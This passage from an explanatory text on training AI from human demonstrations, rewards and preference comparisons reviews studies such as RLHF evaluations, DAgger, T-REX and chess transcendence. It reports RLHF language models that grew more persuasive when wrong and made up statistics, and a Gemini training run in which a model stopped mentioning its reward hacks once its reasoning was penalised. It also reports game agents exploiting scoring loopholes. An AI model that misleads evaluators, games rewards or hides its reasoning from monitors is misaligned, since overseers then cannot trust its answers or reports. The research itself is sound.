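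This difference is useful if a trainer has help. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs in it, but if a second model pointed out a possible bug, they could check it much more easily than they could have found it. If the second model reports that no bugs are left, however, the person has nothing specific to check and has to decide whether to trust the report.

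Judging a task may be too hard for the trainer even when it is easier than performing the task. Reviewing aircraft control software is probably easier than writing it, but most people can do neither. To choose between demonstrating and judging, a trainer needs to know which is easier, but anyone who will rely on the trained machine needs to know whether the judgments were right.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

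*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people correctly judged a language model's output before and after RLHF. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

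Thirty-five people with experience of reading and answering questions judged the reading task, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

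Wen and colleagues trained two models for the reading task, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from users' comparisons of two language models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. A trial had shown that their evaluators also relied on simple tests.

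| | Reading, rewarded on similar arguments | Reading, rewarded on general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers accepted (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, but people accepted more of their answers because the wrong ones had become more convincing. In one version of the reading task, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had tossed a coin.

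The evaluators' comments and the answers show some of the reasons. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one argument began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it made up evidence that people found more believable, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed every test they wrote. In one example, the program written after RLHF fooled the evaluators but passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier program did not fool them and passed 58.3%.

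Wen and colleagues found that laziness doesn't explain the students' mistakes, because the students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). A few gullible people don't explain the results either, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF. When the researchers rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less.

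The reading task directly tests the idea that an explanation makes an answer easier to judge. Every answer came with an argument, which often misled people. Evaluators could look things up in the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too many for most people to read carefully in three minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill or the time limit, so we can't tell from the experiment how much better experts with an hour per question would have done.

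### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model was rarely given enough of the passage to answer the question. During training, the program cut each passage to about 482 tokens. Another language model judged that in 86 to 88% of the examples, the shortened passage no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

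They then repeated the training for the reading model rewarded on general preferences, giving both the model and the reward model the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

When they reintroduced the missing information problem but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages account for most of the improvement. But they defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while reward rises, and that no longer happened. This doesn't fit their summary, which blames the original reward hacking entirely on the missing information. A model could also become more persuasive while its accuracy stayed near chance. That wouldn't meet their definition of reward hacking, but it could still mislead people, and they didn't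 repeat the tests with human evaluators.

A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from researchers who wrote the original paper. They say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned these choices, although it presented its training as standard practice.

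The programming results are less affected. The training program cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. But the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

The original measurements still show that people accepted these wrong answers more often after training. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, especially on reading tasks, but better evidence that a trainer needs to see the facts an answer depends on. A judge who can't see those facts will reward whatever they can see, such as a confident tone or a quotation, and training on those judgments does little to teach a learner to get the facts right.

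### Raters who know different things

One way to get better judgments is to hire people who know the subject. But a doctor may be a poor judge of legal advice, and a program that learns from hundreds of raters lacks information about which ones are reliable on which subjects. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that standard methods treat all the feedback as if it came from one person. They cite an earlier project in which crowd workers often disagreed with the researchers running it, and another that trained raters separately on summaries of news articles and summaries of Reddit posts.

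The usual formula for preference comparisons uses a single number, β, for how reliable raters are. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β vary with the rater and the two behaviours being compared. Suppose one answer deserves a score 2 points higher than another. A rater with β = 1 prefers the better answer 88% of the time, while a rater with β = 0.1 prefers it only 55% of the time, little better than guessing. A doctor might have a β of 1 when comparing two medical answers and 0.1 when comparing two legal ones.

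They tested this with four simulated raters, each reliable about a different range of behaviour, and two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. When the program chose raters at random, the learners scored an average of 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it always asked the most reliable rater for each pair, the averages rose to 756 and 890. The improvement in walking is clear, but balancing scores varied so much across the five runs that some of the difference could be chance.

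Some pairs have no suitable rater. If one answer is about medicine and the other about law, neither a doctor nor a lawyer can compare them well. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid this by choosing pairs of similar behaviours. This raised the average for walking to 950 but lowered the average for balancing to 580, possibly because the program learned less from similar pairs. When they chose similar pairs on which copies of the reward model disagreed, the averages were 794 for balancing and 939 for walking.

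The program in these tests knew each simulated rater's true reliability. With real people, it would have to estimate reliability, for example from how consistently they judge similar pairs. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say their first attempts suggest this will be difficult.

A majority vote doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an expert chooses the better of two answers 95% of the time, while two other raters each choose the more persuasive but worse answer 70% of the time. If all three judge independently, the majority chooses the better answer only about 49% of the time.

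The formula with β can't represent those two raters. Even at β = 0 a rater is right half the time, so the formula allows for ignorance but not for being misled. Some of Wen and colleagues' evaluators were wrong more often than right, and a program that treated their mistakes as random noise would assign a higher probability to the wrong answer as it collected more of their judgments. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem, because people who fall for the same trick agree with one another. Researchers can find such raters by including questions with known answers, but those questions are hardest to find for tasks that nobody can yet do.

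## What the trainer can see of what has been learned

A trainer can judge only the behaviour they see. In training by reward, the learner always acts on its current policy, so its faults tend to show. If the robot in the maze keeps bumping into a wall, the trainer sees it and presses "bad". In plain demonstration, the trainer steers the robot, which makes no choices of its own yet. The trainer can therefore finish a flawless session without any sign that the learned policy will fail in the first unfamiliar cell. In Knox and colleagues' 2011 pilot, policies learned from demonstration consistently did worse alone than the trainers had done at the controls.

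A demonstrator can also see what the robot has learned if they stop steering and let it try. A person who gives reward can watch for an hour and still not see the one situation the learner can't handle.

### Demonstrating without a view of the learner

A demonstrator has to guess what the robot can already do. Someone who overestimates the robot may stop before covering every situation, while someone who underestimates it keeps demonstrating what it has already learned. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) measures both mistakes. It defines teaching *efficacy* as the share of test situations in which the robot succeeds, and teaching *efficiency* as efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations. If a robot succeeds in 90% of situations after six demonstrations, its teacher's efficiency is 15%.

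In their first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics or machine learning held the end of a small robot arm and guided it through a flat maze of 20 by 30 centimetres. The arm had to learn to reach a target from anywhere in a start zone, and the researchers tested it from 140 points in that zone. Everyone taught the task three times:

- with no information about what the arm had learned;
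- with a screen that showed, after each demonstration, the path the arm would now take from each of the 140 points, in green if it succeeded and red if it failed;
- with the same screen and a set of rules for choosing the next demonstration.

The median efficiency was 7.6% without the screen, 13.4% with it and 14% with the rules as well. The gain with the screen was close to 80%, not the roughly 180% that Sena and Howard report, because 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6. Without the screen, people tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven of the 30 got reasonably good results. With it, everyone's robot came close to succeeding from every point. The participants seem to have gone through the three phases in the same order, so practice may account for some of the gain.

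The screen could show everything that mattered because the task was simple. For a harder task, the trainer has to watch the robot make real attempts, which takes time. Sena and Howard therefore asked 36 people at a plant nursery to teach a larger arm to pick plants out of a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. Each attempt took about 25 seconds. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of nine, and everyone taught in three sessions of up to 15 minutes.

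| What the trainer saw during a session | Average efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Plants left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts by the robot | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating the demonstration it had just received | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Attempts at plants the trainer chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Attempts at the four corner plants and the middle one | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

Watching the robot repeat a demonstration hardly helped people, because they learned nothing about how it would handle the other 99 plants. It did let them catch their own mistakes. Nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant, which happened three or four times in each of the other groups. Surprisingly, people who could test any plant did little better than people who saw no attempts. They apparently didn't know which tests would be informative. People who train by reward have a similar problem,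 because they see the learner only in the situations it happens to reach.

Each group taught 27 sessions with 100 plants in the tray, or 2,700 plants in all. If the last column counts the plants still uncovered at the end of each session, the group with the preset tests left about 31% uncovered, compared with 18% for the group that saw nothing. Five attempts took more than two minutes, so a 15-minute session had room for about six demonstrations. Sena and Howard suggest that people either ran out of time or stopped too early. The preset tests helped people get more from each demonstration, but a grower who cares more about saving time than about giving fewer demonstrations might prefer a faster method.

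### When the learner chooses the examples

Another solution is to let the learner request the demonstrations it needs. *Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou and Eiben, 2024) compared this with letting people choose which demonstrations to give. Eighteen people used a joystick to show a simulated agent how to reach a fixed goal from different points along a line. The agent also practised by itself with a programmed reward of −1 per step, 1,000 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for a crash, so the demonstrations sped up reinforcement learning but didn't replace it.

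In one condition, people chose the starting points of all 60 demonstrations before the agent began to practise. Nine of them spread the points evenly, two picked them at random, and three started evenly and then switched to random. The other four looked for "critical" points from which several routes were equally good.

In another condition, the agent requested complete demonstrations from particular starting points while it practised. It chose them by checking its own predictions. Before each step, it estimated the return it would collect from there, Q(s, a). After the step, it compared that estimate with the reward it had just received plus its new estimate:

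δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

If the agent expected a return of 900, lost 1 point for the step and then expected only 500, the error δ would be −401. A large average absolute error over a run suggests that the agent can't yet predict how that route will turn out. When a run's average error was among the larger ones in recent runs, the agent requested a demonstration from the starting point with the largest average error.

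With these requests, the agent settled at a high success rate after about 54,000 practice steps, compared with about 93,000 when people chose the starting points. People also took less than half as long to fulfil the requests, and rated the mental demand at 4.6 instead of 9.1 on a standard workload questionnaire.

Hou and Eiben conclude that what people thought would help the agent differed greatly from what it needed. They illustrate this by plotting one participant's demonstrations, which isn't much evidence about the other 17. In the speed comparison, the agent that learned from people's own choices also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and received every demonstration before it started practising, so some of its slowness may have nothing to do with which examples people picked.

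### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is designed to prevent the compounding errors of behavioural cloning. Its simplest version has five steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program fits a policy to the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner runs this policy, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
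4. The program adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, the program keeps the policy that performs best in testing.

Suppose the robot in the maze turns too early by one cell and enters a cell the trainer never steered it into. Behavioural cloning has no example for that cell. In DAgger, the trainer labels that cell "down", and the next policy learns a way back. The program keeps the older examples so that the new policy can still follow the rest of the route.

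Ross and colleagues also let the expert control some of the steps while the program collects data. The probability that the expert controls a step can start at 1 and shrink each round, for example to 0.5 and then 0.25. This keeps a very poor early policy from reaching states that a better one would never reach. But in their experience, giving the program full control after the first round often works best.

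The guarantee comes from a property called *no regret*. Write ℓᵢ(π) for the loss of policy π on the states that round i's policy visited, using a loss that is never smaller than the rate of wrong actions. Let ε_N be the average loss, over N rounds, of the single policy that does best on all of those states together. DAgger's policies then satisfy

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N

where γ_N shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The left-hand side is an average, so at least one of the policies must have a loss of no more than ε_N + γ_N on the states it visits itself. Behavioural cloning cannot promise this.

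Ross and colleagues combine this with their earlier bound, in which u is the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the number of rounds is roughly proportional to uT, DAgger finds a policy π̂ for which

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε_N + a constant

The extra cost therefore grows in proportion to the length of the task, T, and not its square, as it can with behavioural cloning.

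The guarantee depends on both u and ε_N being small. If one wrong action can send the robot over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. If no policy available to the learner can imitate the expert in the states it reaches, ε_N stays large however many rounds the expert takes part in. The result above also assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires the number of rounds to grow with the square of uT, although Ross and colleagues think a finer analysis could reduce this requirement.

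DAgger requires a lot of work from the expert. Twenty rounds with one 100-step run each produce 2,000 states to label. Labelling can also be harder than performing the task. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees the car respond and adjusts. When the learner is driving, the expert's steering has no effect on the car, so the expert has to decide how to steer without that feedback. The early policies also drive badly, which would be dangerous on a real road. Ross and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing DAgger on video games, where a crash does no harm. In one of the games, the expert was a planning program, which doesn't get tired.

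### Taking over the controls

An *intervention* is less work for the trainer than labelling every state. The learner acts until something goes wrong. The trainer then takes over, steers it out of trouble and gives back control. The trainer demonstrates only the stretches that need it, and the controls respond normally.

Either the trainer or the learner can decide when the trainer gives input. A trainer who decides has to watch closely and react in time. If the learner decides, the trainer can do something else between requests, but a learner that is confidently wrong won't request input. The most successful algorithm in Toris and colleagues' robot study combined the two approaches.

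Hou and Eiben included a version in which the agent decided when it needed help. When it became uncertain, the program rewound the simulation a few moments, the participant steered for a few steps, and the agent resumed. The agent needed about 69,000 steps of practice, fewer than with demonstrations participants chose themselves but more than with complete demonstrations it requested. The interventions took participants 3.6 times as long as the requested demonstrations, and participants found them about as mentally demanding as choosing demonstrations themselves.

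Hou and Eiben think the interventions were less useful because most of them showed the agent how to get out of trouble rather than avoid it. This is a reasonable objection to relying on corrections alone when the trainer can give only a limited number of examples. But their agent could also learn to recover by practising with a programmed reward. A learner that only imitates has no other way to learn this, so corrections are probably more useful to it.

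### Telling the trainer what is unclear

A trainer can watch the robot fail and still not know what to demonstrate next. Suppose a person is teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. In every demonstration, they keep the cup nearly upright, but they move it past a laptop at a distance of 10 centimetres one time and 50 the next. They may not care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the coffee.

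Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show why demonstrations alone can't settle this. In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ measures one feature of the demonstration, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability. A person who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) and a person who cares but wasn't paying attention (βᵢ = 0) therefore produce the same demonstrations.

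Their program looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been attending to them. It compares the demonstrations with simulated ones to judge how much variation is normal. It then displays a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests more demonstrations. When it fits the reward, it gives the new demonstrations a high β for the feature it named and a low β for the others, and does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

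Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, giving three further demonstrations for each of two tasks. Everyone tried three conditions: demonstrating with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current policy, and after reading a sentence naming the feature it was missing. On a scale from the worst to the best available behaviour, the robot's choices under the learned reward improved by 0.021 when people had read the sentence, but got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when people had watched the robot.

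Participants who watched the robot's behaviour therefore did no better than those who had no guidance. Afterwards, they often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn, whereas those who had read the sentence mostly reported concentrating on the right feature. This weakens the case for training by reward, because it suggests that seeing a fault doesn't always reveal its cause. But the participants watched only one run before each set of demonstrations, while a trainer who gives reward sees many.

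The sentence helped mainly by changing how the algorithm interpreted the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues fitted the reward without the special weights, the demonstrations people gave after reading the sentence also made the robot slightly worse, by 0.017. When they used the weights in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Without the sentence, however, there is no good reason to assume that people were attending to the missing feature.

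The sentence didn't significantly reduce the workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. One person who liked watching said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path. The study also doesn't show how well the program detects gaps with real people, because the researchers made sure that the sentence always named the right feature.

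### Extra information for trainers who give reward

A trainer who gives reward sees the learner act, but can't see how confident it is or easily remember how it did ten games ago. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested whether displaying this information would help. It analysed the results of 51 people who trained TAMER agents over the internet to play Tetris, as often as they liked for a week. One group used the ordinary interface. Another also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a third saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about each placement.

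| | Ordinary interface | Past performance | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in time spent training | – | 220% | 128% |
| Increase in feedback | – | 165% | 390% |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 927 | 1,242 | 645 |

Both displays made people train for longer and give more feedback, but the group that gave the most feedback ended up with the worst agents. The differences in lines cleared weren't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either display changed the final result. It does show that a large increase in feedback doesn't necessarily bring a matching improvement.

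The program's measure of uncertainty may explain this. It was a weighted sum of the distances from the current state to the three nearest states that had received feedback, with weights of 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15 from nearest to farthest. If those distances are 1, 2 and 4, the uncertainty is 1.75. One key press in the current state adds a distance of 0, which lowers the uncertainty to 0.6. The drop is the same whether the press is right or wrong, so a trainer who wants shorter bars can get them by pressing any key.

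Li and colleagues think this is roughly what happened, and they cite the management saying "you get what you measure". People who saw the uncertainty chart gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with a tall pile in the middle, where the researchers suspect feedback was of little use. People in that group who gave more focused feedback had better agents. A longer version of the study, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, by Li, Whiteson and colleagues, adds a simulation that supports this explanation. It also reports that trainers in the uncertainty group who scored higher for empathy on a questionnaire had worse agents. That correlation was strong, but it was one of 24 the researchers tested.

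The uncertainty display could fail even if people used it sensibly. It measures only how much feedback the agent has received nearby, so it can show low uncertainty where the agent has learned the wrong thing. The agents in Hou and Eiben's study instead estimated uncertainty from errors in their own predictions, which a careless trainer can't reduce just by giving feedback.

Li and colleagues also describe an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which the agent used its gaze to show its uncertainty and the actions it was considering. Trainers gave less unnecessary guidance, but the agent didn't learn any better. In another experiment, Knox and others had the agent choose actions it rated as worse whenever feedback became sparse. Trainers gave more feedback, but the agents performed worse. This also undermined the main advantage of watching, because the trainer no longer saw the agent's best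 attempt.

### What watching leaves out

A trainer sees only samples of a policy's behaviour, so can easily miss rare faults. A policy that fails in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the runs are typical of what the learner will face later. If a robot always starts from the same cell during training, a thousand successful runs are little evidence of how it will do from another cell.

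Good training can reduce what the trainer sees. A beginner wanders through the maze, so the trainer sees how it acts in many different cells. Once it has learned the 19-move route, it follows that route every time, and the trainer no longer sees it in the other ten cells. If someone later blocks part of the route, the trainer is in much the same position as a demonstrator who only ever steered the learner along that route.

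The trainer also can't see the predictions that guide the learner's behaviour. In MacGlashan and colleagues' robot experiment, a TAMER learner was behaving correctly, and its movements didn't show how close its predictions for the two actions had become. A single press of approval then made it abandon the behaviour the press was meant to reinforce.

A reward model fitted to preference comparisons is harder for the trainer to see. Two reward models can match every choice people made and still score an unusual answer differently. Researchers can look for such cases by checking answers with very high scores, but someone who only makes comparisons may never see the scores.

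### Written reasoning and a misplaced penalty

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a trainer or another program can check that reasoning as well as the answer. If a model plans to pass a programming test by storing the expected outputs, it may write that down.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so its figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

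During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

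The 61% drop is in the number of words, not the number of hacks mentioned. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start and 126 times at the end. With the shares above, it would have mentioned about 89 hacks at the start and about 80 at the end, a drop of only 10%. Most of the drop in words must therefore have come from something else, such as shorter discussions of each hack.

Dragan and Popa use the incident to show why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A trainer who penalises a bad plan wants the model to stop following such plans, but the model can also avoid the penalty by not writing the plan down. Anyone who judged this run only by its written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking, but judging by the solutions, it seemed to be growing.

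## Whether an imitator can outdo its demonstrator

In Knox and colleagues' pilot, the policies learned from demonstration scored no higher than the students who had demonstrated. A simple argument suggests that an imitator can never do better than this. Suppose the learner copies its demonstrator perfectly, so that in every state it takes each action with the same probability as the demonstrator. If both start from the same place, every possible run is equally likely for both, and their average scores must be equal:

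J(π̂ | R) = J(π_D | R) for every reward R

Here π̂ is the learner's policy and π_D is the demonstrator's. The equation holds whether R is the score in the task or the trainer's own standard. If a trainer takes 25 moves on average to steer the robot to the water, a perfect copy also takes 25 on average, even if the trainer's best run took 21.

Having several demonstrators doesn't by itself let an imitator outdo the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider a learner with unlimited data from a group of experts who all face the same questions equally often. The best fit to this data gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities for it. The learner's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

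The argument that an imitator can't outdo its demonstrator applies only to perfect copies. Most departures from the demonstrator make a policy worse, as with the compounding errors of behavioural cloning, but some make it better. Researchers have found several ways to produce these improvements, each of which requires a further assumption.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose a demonstrator picks the right move 70% of the time in every cell of the maze. They will complete the 19-move route without a mistake about once in 900 attempts (0.7¹⁹ ≈ 0.001). A copy that always takes the most common recorded move will complete it every time, as long as the right move is the most common one recorded in each cell along the route. If each cell offers only two moves, three recorded visits to a cell will identify the right one 78% of the time, and 25 visits will identify it 98% of the time.

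Language models and similar programs do something close to this when they generate at a low *temperature*. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the program favours its most probable option. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If four moves have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 raises the first to 0.94, and 0.25 raises it to 0.999.

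Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained three neural networks to predict the next character in written records of Lichess games, without showing them a board or the rules. The first network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached ratings of about 1500, well above the players they had learned from. At a temperature of 1, they did not exceed those players, as expected from the ceiling argument.

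Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move in the critical position is often a good one.

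The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't beat them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Consistent with this, moves in the common positions they could measure became less varied as the rating limit rose. With only three networks, the explanation is plausible but not well tested.

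Averaging demonstrations makes an imitator worse when most demonstrators share an error. Suppose 60% of the people teaching Mountain Car drive straight at the hill, and 40% back up first. An imitator that reproduces this mixture reaches the goal in about 40% of its runs, while one that always takes the most common action never reaches it.

Even then, an imitator may outdo its demonstrators if they know about different things. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of medical questions correctly and 30% of legal ones, while a lawyer does the reverse. On a test split equally between the two subjects, each scores 60%. If they write equally often about both subjects, a perfect copy of their combined writing also scores 60%. But if each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the copy scores 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), without any change in temperature. The ceiling argument no longer applies, because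 it depends on the experts answering the same questions equally often.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this *skill selection* and the averaging of mistakes *skill denoising*. They tested both by training a small language model on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts who were wrong about many of the facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts but made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, it stayed close to the experts' accuracy. When the experts specialised and wrote mostly about what they knew, the model became nearly perfect, even though each expert knew at most 10% of the facts.

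Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer, such as naming the capital of the country where a person was born. One expert might know the country and another its capital, but neither would know both. A larger model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right. They point out that writing out this fact turns the task back into skill selection, because each step then needs only a fact that some expert knows.

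An imitator can therefore know more than any one of its demonstrators, but that is different from finding something none of them could have found. Zhang and colleagues warn that their chess results are not evidence of new solutions, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Extrapolating from worse to better

Demonstrations of varying quality can indicate how to improve on the best of them. Suppose a trainer steers the robot to the water in 29, 25 and 21 moves and ranks the runs from worst to best. A reward of −1 per move explains that ranking and implies that 19 moves would be better still, so the learner can search for a route that nobody showed it.

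*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, an algorithm based on this idea. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of short clips from the ranked runs to fit a reward under which the clips from better runs score higher. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well on this reward. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly ideal, so it tends to reproduce the faults of a poor demonstrator.

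D-REX, by the same research group, needs no ranking from a person. Brown and colleagues first clone the demonstrator's policy, then add noise to make the clone play worse. At noise level ε, the clone takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise. They rank the runs by noise level, on the assumption that more noise means worse play, and give them to T-REX. For video games, they used 20 runs at each of five noise levels, from 0.02 to 1.

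The researchers tested both algorithms on Atari video games, mostly with demonstrations by partly trained programs instead of people. For T-REX, they ranked 12 recordings per game by their true scores, but hid the score from the network that learned the reward.

| Game | T-REX: best demonstration | T-REX: learner | D-REX: best demonstration | D-REX: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
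| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX beat it in six of seven, and also in two tasks with simulated walking robots. These results somewhat overstate the learners' performance, because each learner's score comes from the best of three training runs. The researchers picked that run using the true score, which a user with only demonstrations wouldn't have.

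The huge scores in Q\*bert are poor evidence that the learners inferred the demonstrators' goal. The D-REX learner exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The T-REX learner scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that no demonstration contained, even though its learned reward predicted true scores badly. In Pong, T-REX learned to prefer long games, which were a feature of the better demonstrations but don't win matches.

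Brown and colleagues also tried T-REX on recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score. The learner beat the best human run in three games, including Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 against 4,210. It failed in two games that require navigating a maze while pursuing several goals. In one of them, Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 0 against a human best of 2,600. In another test, online workers ranked the programs' demonstrations. Their majority choices matched the true order for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With those rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

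An imitator can outdo a poor demonstrator and still perform far worse than a program trained on the true reward. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the worst set of demonstrations reached a distance of at most 12.5. T-REX reached 46.9, while an ordinary reinforcement learning program trained on the true reward reached 199.

The D-REX paper gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the average demonstration when the reward is a weighted sum of features:

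J(best) − J(demonstrations) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

The left-hand side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible policy under the true reward. On the right, e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and d is the largest difference between the feature expectations of the learned policy and those of the best one. The formula also requires the absolute values of the weights to add up to no more than 1. If γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator's return has to be more than 2 points below the best possible return for the guarantee to hold. An improvement is therefore easier to guarantee on a bad demonstrator than on a good one. But nobody can measure e without knowing the true reward, and a large error in a single state is enough to make e large.

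Adding noise also can't reveal an error that the demonstrator makes every time. If someone always drives straight at the hill in Mountain Car, the car may only ever back up because of random actions. D-REX would rank runs with those actions below the failed demonstration. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks, and proposes estimating the skill of different demonstrators from the data instead. In the nine tasks Brown and colleagues tried, performance did fall fairly steadily as they added noise.

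### A head start for reinforcement learning

If the task has its own score, the learner can imitate at first and then improve by trial and error. The demonstrator's ability no longer limits the learner, because improvement is then measured by the score.

Suay tested this on Keepaway, a simulated football game in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. The player with the ball can hold it or pass to the nearer or farther teammate, and the reward is the time until the team loses the ball. Three people each demonstrated 20 games with a keyboard. One had researched Keepaway for years, another had practised about 100 games, and the third, an expert in learning from demonstration, had practised ten.

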